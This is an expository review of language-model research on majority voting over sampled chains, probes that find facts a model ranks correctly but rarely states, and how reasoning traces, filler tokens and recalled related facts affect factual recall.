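Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because there were many small losses and a few large gains. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the right answer 15% of the time and one particular wrong answer much more often. A large vote is almost always wrong on these, so each loses 15 points. On two others, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and several wrong answers share the rest. A large vote is almost always right on these, so each gains 60 points. The model always gets one of the remaining two right and the other wrong. Voting then lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises average accuracy from 27% to 30%.

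In the real data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

The 56.6% figure is less alarming than it seems because the most common answer was wrong on nearly all of these questions, so a single chain was already more likely to be wrong than right. Llama-3-8B's accuracy of 27.3% is also barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the correct answers that voting removed may have been lucky guesses.

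The baseline in that study is a single random sample, whereas *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with greedy decoding, using five samples from models with a billion parameters or fewer. In seven of eight comparisons on maths problems, voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points. In the eighth it lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%, but that result comes from one run on 200 problems. Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. In 80–90% of these cases the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so strong agreement on a wrong answer was rarely the cause. Taking more samples might well have prevented some of these errors.

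Strong agreement was often wrong on GPQA Diamond. When at least three-quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right on 52.5% of questions, compared with about 30% on the other questions. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 28.6% and about 32%, so strong agreement did not help identify correct answers, though only 35 questions reached that level.

### What the end of one chain conceals

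The same study of GPQA Diamond provides good evidence that a single chain can hide alternative answers. It compares the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave the option letter it wrote with the probability it gave the next most likely letter at that moment. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median odds in favour of the written letter were at least 780 million to one, so the model typically gave the other letters almost no probability by the time it answered.

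The answer mostly follows from what the chain already contains, just as "64" follows from a line that ends in "= 64". A reader who saw only one chain and the probabilities at its last token could not tell that other chains reach a different answer with equal certainty.

Those probabilities also don't help anyone choose between the chains. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples had very high probabilities, compared with 76% of wrong ones. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* finds no detectable difference between correct and wrong samples for the same question. The 82% and 76% partly reflect which questions are easy, which doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

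### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Voting depends on wrong answers being scattered, so Althoubi tested whether reasoning changes how scattered they are. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so the same weights can be compared in both modes. The full study has 74,944 samples, eight per question, from two Qwen3 models in both modes and four other models.

The measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same question, picked at random, give the same answer:

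$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If six wrong samples split 3, 2 and 1 among three answers, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.27. If they split 5 and 1, it is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.67. With four correct samples added, the correct answer would win a vote in the first case, 4 to 3, and lose in the second, 5 to 4.

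Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. For Qwen3-32B the results were:

| Test | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Questions mostly wrong, off | Questions mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, an easier maths competition | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
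| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, with ten options | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

With reasoning on, the models make errors on fewer and harder questions, which could raise the index by itself. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, though the sizes of the differences are uncertain because some comparisons rest on a dozen or two dozen questions. Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per question with reasoning off, against 7,066 with it on, so the comparison is closer to short versus long reasoning than to no reasoning versus reasoning.

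More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote. These are the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, and the table's last two columns give their share. Averaged over both model sizes and all five tests, reasoning cut this share from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Voting corrects nearly all the errors on questions that a model mostly gets right, but few of the errors on questions it mostly gets wrong. Reasoning moves many questions from the second group to the first, where voting works well. On the questions that stay in the second group, though, the wrong answers are more alike and so harder to outvote. These two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed 31% of Qwen3-8B's single-sample errors with reasoning on and 32% with it off.

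The balance isn't exact on every test. On the other four tests combined, voting removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors. The evidence that concentration hurts on the mostly-wrong questions is also weak. When one to three of the eight samples were right, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

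Althoubi says this concentration of errors is why agreement was such a poor guide in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. It can't be the main reason, because neither model in that study was a reasoning model.

Agreement remained a good guide across questions of mixed difficulty. For the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.96, and slightly lower with reasoning on than off. It did worse on GPQA Diamond alone, scoring 0.61 to 0.80 across all the models, partly because lucky guesses can't be distinguished from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B, which had the lowest AUROC, got 38.6% of the four-option questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only 18% of the answers, and about half of its correct answers were luck. By Althoubi's calculation, even a perfect signal of the model's knowledge could then score no higher than 0.74.

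### Agreement on a letter

On multiple-choice tests, samples can also agree because of an option's position in the list. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the model's overall error rate of 52%.

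The prompts for those runs didn't ask for a chain of thought, so the results provide little evidence about agreement between chains. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, was tested both with and without a request for reasoning. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 39% of the time without the request and 28% with it. This suggests that agreement between chains is somewhat better evidence of a correct answer than agreement between direct answers.

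To test the effect of position, Ding took 48 of the questions and drew 50 samples for each of three option orders, the original and two random ones. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time regardless of its content, compared with 25% for an even spread. When fifty samples all answer "C", their agreement may therefore partly reflect a bias toward some letters over others.

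Accuracy fell too, from 50% to 29% for the mini model and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though with 48 questions the margins of error overlap. The bias against D can't easily explain the drop, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order. The models may have seen some of these questions in training with the options in their original order, or the drop may be partly chance.

### Samples share the model's mistakes

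When forty samples from the same weights and prompt give the same answer, that is mainly evidence that another sample would give it too. Agreement alone can't show that a model knows something, because a learned misconception can produce it just as well.

A second model trained by another company seems to be a better check than more samples from the first, but how much better depends on the questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. On finance questions, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues counted 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, compared with 45 expected if the two models failed independently. That comparison overstates how much the models have in common, because hard questions are hard for both.

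Ding avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected from how often each model picks each letter. With so few questions, a handful of tempting options or mistakes in the answer key could account for much of this agreement. On one question, all four models that Ding compared chose D, although the answer key lists B.

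Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which allow far more wrong answers than questions with four options, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake. Combining the probe of Llama-3.1-8B with a probe of Qwen2.5-14B reading the same answer raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors on the science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

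## Facts a model can recognise but almost never says

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, more samples won't help, but its weights may still hold the right answer. Tan and colleagues' probe found signs of such errors in the hidden states, but detecting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. To show that a model knows a fact it never states, researchers have to test whether it ranks the right answer above the wrong ones.

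### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition in *Inside-Out*. For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of correct answers in all their wordings and *B* a set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring method *S* gives every candidate a number. The model's knowledge under that method is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

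$$K(q;S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one and 0 otherwise, including for a tie. If *K* is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance. Nobody can try every external score, so Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and a verification score. The verification score measures how strongly the model favours "correct" over "incorrect" when shown a proposed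 answer. Their internal score came from a linear probe.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's samples, together with the official answer "Volvo Buses", gave two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Verification score | Probe |
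|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Output probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders only three of the eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. Adjusting for length lowers that to two. The verification score does better but doesn't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

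The probe's success in this example is less impressive than "full knowledge" suggests. It gives even "Volvo Buses" below a 50% chance of being correct, and it scores "Volvo" only just above "BMW Group". A rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right, and a random ordering would do so one time in fifteen. The example explains the measure well, but evidence for hidden knowledge has to come from the full set of questions.

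### A thousand answers to each question

The study used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. On the 64% of questions where the official answer did not come up, the researchers added it to the candidates.

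A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled each candidate answer correct or incorrect. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated that more than 99% were right. But most candidates are obviously wrong, which raises that figure, and for manufacturer questions about 9% of the answers labelled correct were wrong. One such mistake can change a fact from fully known to partly known, or the reverse, so *K* is a safer measure than the count of perfect rankings.

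The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer that the model had produced at a temperature of 2.

In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the probe ranked answers better than the best external score, by 40% on average. This is a relative difference, such as a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. The verification score was the best external score in every combination. Llama's gap is small because asking it whether an answer is right recovers much of what the probe finds, though Llama rarely writes that answer unprompted.

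On 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the official answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

Chance can explain few of these cases when a question has many candidate answers. The models gave more than 200 different answers to the average spouse question, so a random ordering would rarely put the right name first. Manufacturer questions can have far fewer candidates, as the one about the bus shows, so chance could explain more of those cases. But adding the official answer increased the number of perfect rankings for all three models on all four subjects.

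### How little sampling recovers

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method of choosing among the 1,000 samples gave a correct answer. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
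| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, official answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

On short factual questions, a vote over 1,000 answers gained 0.8 points over greedy decoding, whereas a vote over forty chains gained PaLM 18 points on grade-school maths. Using the probe to rank the answers gained 2.5 points. Adding the official answer to the candidates gained another 8.3 points, but no user could obtain that gain without an answer key. If the probe's rankings count as knowledge, repeated sampling also underuses what the model knows on these questions.

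Coverage, the share of questions on which a correct answer came up at least once, was 44.3%, more than twice the greedy accuracy. But the probe picked a correct answer on only about half of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers it missed were guesses, and their result for Gemma fits this. Gemma had the highest coverage of the three models, but the probe improved on its greedy accuracy by only one point. High pass@k and hidden facts are therefore largely separate findings.

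The study prompted the models to answer directly with only a name, so it did not test what they might recall with a reasoning trace. Traces do help models recall some facts they otherwise miss. The study also used only one wording of each question, so "never in 1,000 samples" applies only to that prompt.

### What the probe may have learned

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be knowledge of the fact. Gekhman and colleagues designed the training to avoid two shortcuts. They took the wrong answers from the model because most answers invented by a researcher would have been improbable, and the probe could have learned to detect improbable text. The probe could also have learned to recognise familiar questions if the correct examples came mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. Training on known questions reduces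 this risk, and the shortcut can't help in the test, which ranks answers to the same question.

The researchers also removed training questions that appeared in the test set. For marriages, they made sure no one was the subject in one set and the spouse in the other. They didn't check whether the shortcuts would have mattered with ordinary training data.

These controls don't rule out cues in the wording of the answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers. That classifier separated right from wrong answers across many questions, and such features may be much less useful for ranking plausible names for one question. Still, all the baselines in *Inside-Out* are probabilities from the model. A text-only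 baseline on the same candidates would show how much of the 40% comes from wording.

Villuri and colleagues' main criticism is that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time. A probe of its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them well, at 0.89. This difference was larger for valid conclusions but never fell below zero, where the answer would change to no. Raising the cut-off above zero increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the hidden states.

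This objection is strong against any study that compares a probe only with what a model says. It is weaker against *Inside-Out*, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking, and the verification score already measures the model's preference between two verdicts. But the verification score used one prompt and no training, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs. The formal definition requires the probe to beat every external score, and a better-designed external score might come closer to matching it.

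Other work finds that hidden states add little to information available elsewhere. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to a detector based on outputs raised its AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over predictions from features of the prompt. That paper also notes that a model need not represent correctness at all, since correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world. In both studies, the task was to judge whether a response is right, not to pick the right name out of a list, so the small gains don't contradict the 40%.

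### Truth or association

A probe might also rank names by how strongly the model associates them with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but the model has learned a real connection between the two names. To find errors of this kind, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

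For Llama-3-8B, detection methods distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true.

If the *Inside-Out* probe works this way, it would easily pick someone's spouse from a list of strangers but might fail if the list included a sibling or a business partner. That would still be knowledge of a sort, since knowing that two people are married includes knowing that their names are linked, but it would fall short of knowing what the link is. Earlier work also suggests that such probes capture something narrow. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found signs of truthfulness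 in hidden states, but a probe trained on one kind of task generalised only to tasks that needed similar skills. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested the *Inside-Out* probe on the same four subjects.

There is some evidence that a model's hidden states hold information about its own memory. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes of another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes of the model's own, because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This difference makes sense if the weights already store the facts but usually not the answers to maths problems.

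### Recognising an answer and recalling it

The probe in *Inside-Out* reads hidden states that the model computes after it has been given both the question and a candidate answer. Scoring "Volvo Buses" therefore requires a new run with that answer in the input. A high score doesn't show that the name was present in the hidden states when the model wrote "BMW", just as a second chain that reaches 25 doesn't show that the first run had computed 25.

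People can also recognise names they couldn't have recalled. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap arises in language models by teaching eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model confirms a fact by choosing between two words, but to state a name it must choose each token from its whole vocabulary.

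Recognition tests can also overstate what a model knows. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact and trained models on the new version, the models generated the new answer but confirmed both the old and new ones. The ranking test is stricter because the correct answer has to rank above the alternatives.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that models can also state some apparently hidden facts when prompted differently. In their tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice questions, reversing the order did not put any of the 13 models at a disadvantage. The models had evidently encoded the link in both directions but had difficulty producing the name.

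### Looking for the answer before the model writes it

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside runs where the model answered incorrectly. They read the hidden states of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters at the end of the prompt, before any answer appeared. A trained probe compared the first token of the right answer with the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

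In 27–31% of the failures, where the model preferred a wrong first token, the probe ranked the right one highest. A control probe trained on randomly chosen "right" answers did so in 10–15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine options. This is better evidence than a score computed with the answer in view, though it covers only the first token of a name. Two other ways of reading the hidden states gave similar or somewhat higher rates, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures, so the overall rate is more reliable than the claim that any particular fact was present.

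Ruscio and Thompson then adjusted the final hidden state to give the right token as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds. The right token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, but the model completed the right answer in only 30–38%. Among failures in which the right token had trailed by a similar amount, those with readable answers recovered less often, by 7 to 16 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had been close to writing the readable answers.

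They also found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. Copying hidden states from the successful run into the failed one made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied states came from a different question. For these facts, the prompt format determined whether the model gave the correct answer, which is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' interpretation.

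### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and grading 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation. Much larger models also fail to recall facts they have stored, especially obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in their sample, but without a reasoning trace it recalled only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and found a similar gap between confirming facts and stating them.

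Neither study used a probe or drew close to 1,000 samples per question, so they show that recall often fails in large models but not that some answers never appear. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) uses hidden states from models with up to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, particularly for less common statistics. But such a linear model can estimate a region's income from other information in the hidden states, such as how urban the region is, even if the language model never stored the figure.

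Villuri and colleagues' results suggest that the hidden part of a model's knowledge may shrink as models get larger, at least for logic. The probe's advantage over the model's own preference between "YES" and "NO" fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. It is unclear whether the same happens with facts, and outsiders can't run the test on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 because their developers don't give access to the hidden states.

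## Switching reasoning off or replacing its text

The models in *Inside-Out* gave only direct answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues measured what a reasoning trace adds by running Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA-Verified, most of which ask for a single obscure fact, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions covering the same four subjects as *Inside-Out*. The models had no search tool and answered each question up to 100 times in each mode.

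Reasoning raised coverage (pass@k) for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. Coverage nearly doubled in the most extreme case, Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. In mathematics, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their trained versions given enough samples. Here, the traces led to answers that rarely or never appeared in 100 direct samples. If a trace only made fairly likely answers more likely, direct answers should have caught up as they did in mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues call these rare or missing answers "effectively unreachable" without reasoning, which is a little strong, since a model that fails 100 times in a row can still have a success rate of up to 3%.

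About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, so reasoning had little chance to help by splitting them into steps. The more complex questions showed no clear sign of gaining more from reasoning, but there were too few to rule out a difference.

Reasoning improves accuracy on average, but it also turns a fair number of right answers wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning turned 11.7% of all questions from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about four points. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. When a right answer was lost, the reasoning trace often contained phrases like "Hmm, not sure". If the answers were sampled, though,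 some would also change between two runs in the same mode, so reasoning may not have caused every loss.

### Which facts a trace recovers

A trace can help a model recall a fact only if the model's weights contain it. Calderon and colleagues checked this by having models complete the passage each fact came from. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founding members and breaks off at "along with bassist", where the model should supply Bobby Paterson. A second version follows the same passage with a direct question about the bassist. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's eight answers to either version are right.

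The researchers then asked about the fact without the passage, with reasoning off and on. The table uses their published percentages to work out how often a trace helped with facts that the model didn't know without one:

| Model | Encoded but not known directly, share of all facts | Of these, known with a trace | Not encoded, share of all facts | Of these, known with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
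| GPT-5 | 33.7% | 64% | 4.8% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.8% | 58% | 1.9% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.3% | 52% | 17.2% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1% | 42% | 8.9% | 6% |

Traces recovered encoded facts several times as often as facts that were not encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts, so its 16% recovery rate for them is unreliable. But GPT-5-mini had more than 350, and the difference was still large.

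Calderon and colleagues conclude that a trace mainly helps the model find facts it has stored. They concede that the contrast doesn't rule out inference, because a model that never learned a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They reply that questions about single facts leave little to infer. This is convincing for the name of a bassist, but less so for the club where Oasis played their first gig. A model might reach that answer by recalling that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there.

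Another possible explanation is that a trace only makes the answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. A model that goes from no right answers in eight samples to two in eight has higher coverage but is still unreliable. To test this explanation, Calderon and colleagues counted the questions each model would get right in at least a given share of its samples, and varied that share from low to high. If a trace only adds variety, it should raise the count when the required share is low and reduce it when the share is high.

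For most of the models that developers had trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, traces helped across the whole range, which more variety can't explain. The Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote traces only because the prompt asked them to. With traces, they got more questions right at least occasionally but fewer right nearly every time. GPT-4.1, also prompted to write traces, improved modestly on both measures. The full benefit may therefore require training to reason, though these model families also differ in size and in many other ways.

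Reasoning added the most percentage points where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited. But without reasoning, the model had failed to recall far more of the rare facts than the popular ones. Reasoning recovered about 55% of the rare facts it had missed and about 73% of the popular ones, so rare facts remained harder to recover even with reasoning.

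### Filler instead of reasoning

To test whether the words in a trace matter, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then wrote a new answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, its accuracy with one sample was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%.

Part of this gain might come from being in reasoning mode, which the model may have practised more in training. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the phrase appeared only once. The repeated phrase consistently did better, so length helped even when the mode and the words were the same.

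One example is a question about the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its trace contained little more than a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model couldn't carry out. A long run of "Let me think." also led to 2018, while a single one led to a wrong answer. One question proves little, especially when the wrong answer is only a year off, but the averages may be made up of cases like this.

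A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the hidden states from earlier ones. Extra tokens therefore let the model do more computation, whatever their content. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved only until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, and it declined from about 4,000 onwards.

No amount of filler did as well as the model's own traces on a measure that gives most weight to large *k*. With one sample, however, filler recovered most of the gain from the model's own traces, which gave average accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, measured on slightly fewer questions. The content of the traces seems to matter more for reaching answers that the model rarely gives.

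Older models didn't benefit from filler. Wei and colleagues found no effect in 2022, and an early discussion was titled *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens*. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. By late 2025 this had changed. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems that it had to answer without reasoning.

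Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside a model as it processes filler. Putting dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the model using the extra tokens to work on that question.

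For questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers decoded the hidden state at each position into its most likely tokens. The first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

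Brauer and colleagues also copied the stored states for the filler from one run into another, where the question added the same number to a different fact. This typically raised the source run's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore held information that influenced the answer, even though the visible text was only dots.

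Extra computation can't explain every gain from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the examples in the prompt. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers without worked examples, filler still helped after the researchers blocked the filler tokens from using any earlier text, including the question, so the model can't have been working on the question at those positions. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or helped merely by shifting the position of the answer.

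The choice of filler can also greatly reduce accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly about 90% of the time without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or fruits cut it almost to zero, partly because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers. Gekhman and colleagues' result with "Let me think." may therefore depend partly on that phrase, and the single-phrase control doesn't rule out that repeating the phrase has effects besides adding computation.

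### Related facts as cues

The models' own traces usually listed possible answers, described searches and mentioned facts related to the question. To test whether those facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues used another model to extract them from Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces. They removed facts that repeated the question and statements that linked it to either the correct answer or Flash's own answer. Then they gave Flash the remaining facts and asked the question again, either with reasoning off or with the facts in place of a trace.

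Even with reasoning off, the list recovered most of the coverage gained from reasoning. It also clearly beat filler of about the same length, so the extra tokens alone can't explain the improvement. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as the full trace and used far less text.

For example, Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the other facts, it again answered Birendra. With filler instead of the facts, it named the seventh king.

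Nepal's kings are an unusually easy case for this method because a model that has the first nine only needs to continue the list. Listing a band's other members also makes the bassist's name easier to recall, but less directly, because nothing in the list implies that name.

A list can also reveal the answer. The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less but still did better than filler. This stricter filter can still miss clues. If the model had already settled on an answer while writing the trace, it may have gone on to write facts that hinted at that answer without naming it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from that earlier choice.

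Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts also relies on cues. The passage about the band Love and Money lists the other founders before the model has to name the bassist. A trace may work partly by recreating the context in which the model learned a fact. This would explain why a model can complete the passage correctly but fail on a question without those cues, and why writing a few related facts first often helps.

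### When the recalled facts are false

Cues that come from the model itself can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each extracted fact with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could search the web. They then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact:

| Question set | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false fact |
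|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so this comparison doesn't show that the false facts caused the errors. To control for difficulty, the researchers looked at questions with at least ten traces with false facts and ten without. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers among the traces with false facts against the share among the others, then fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts go with fewer right answers even on the same question.

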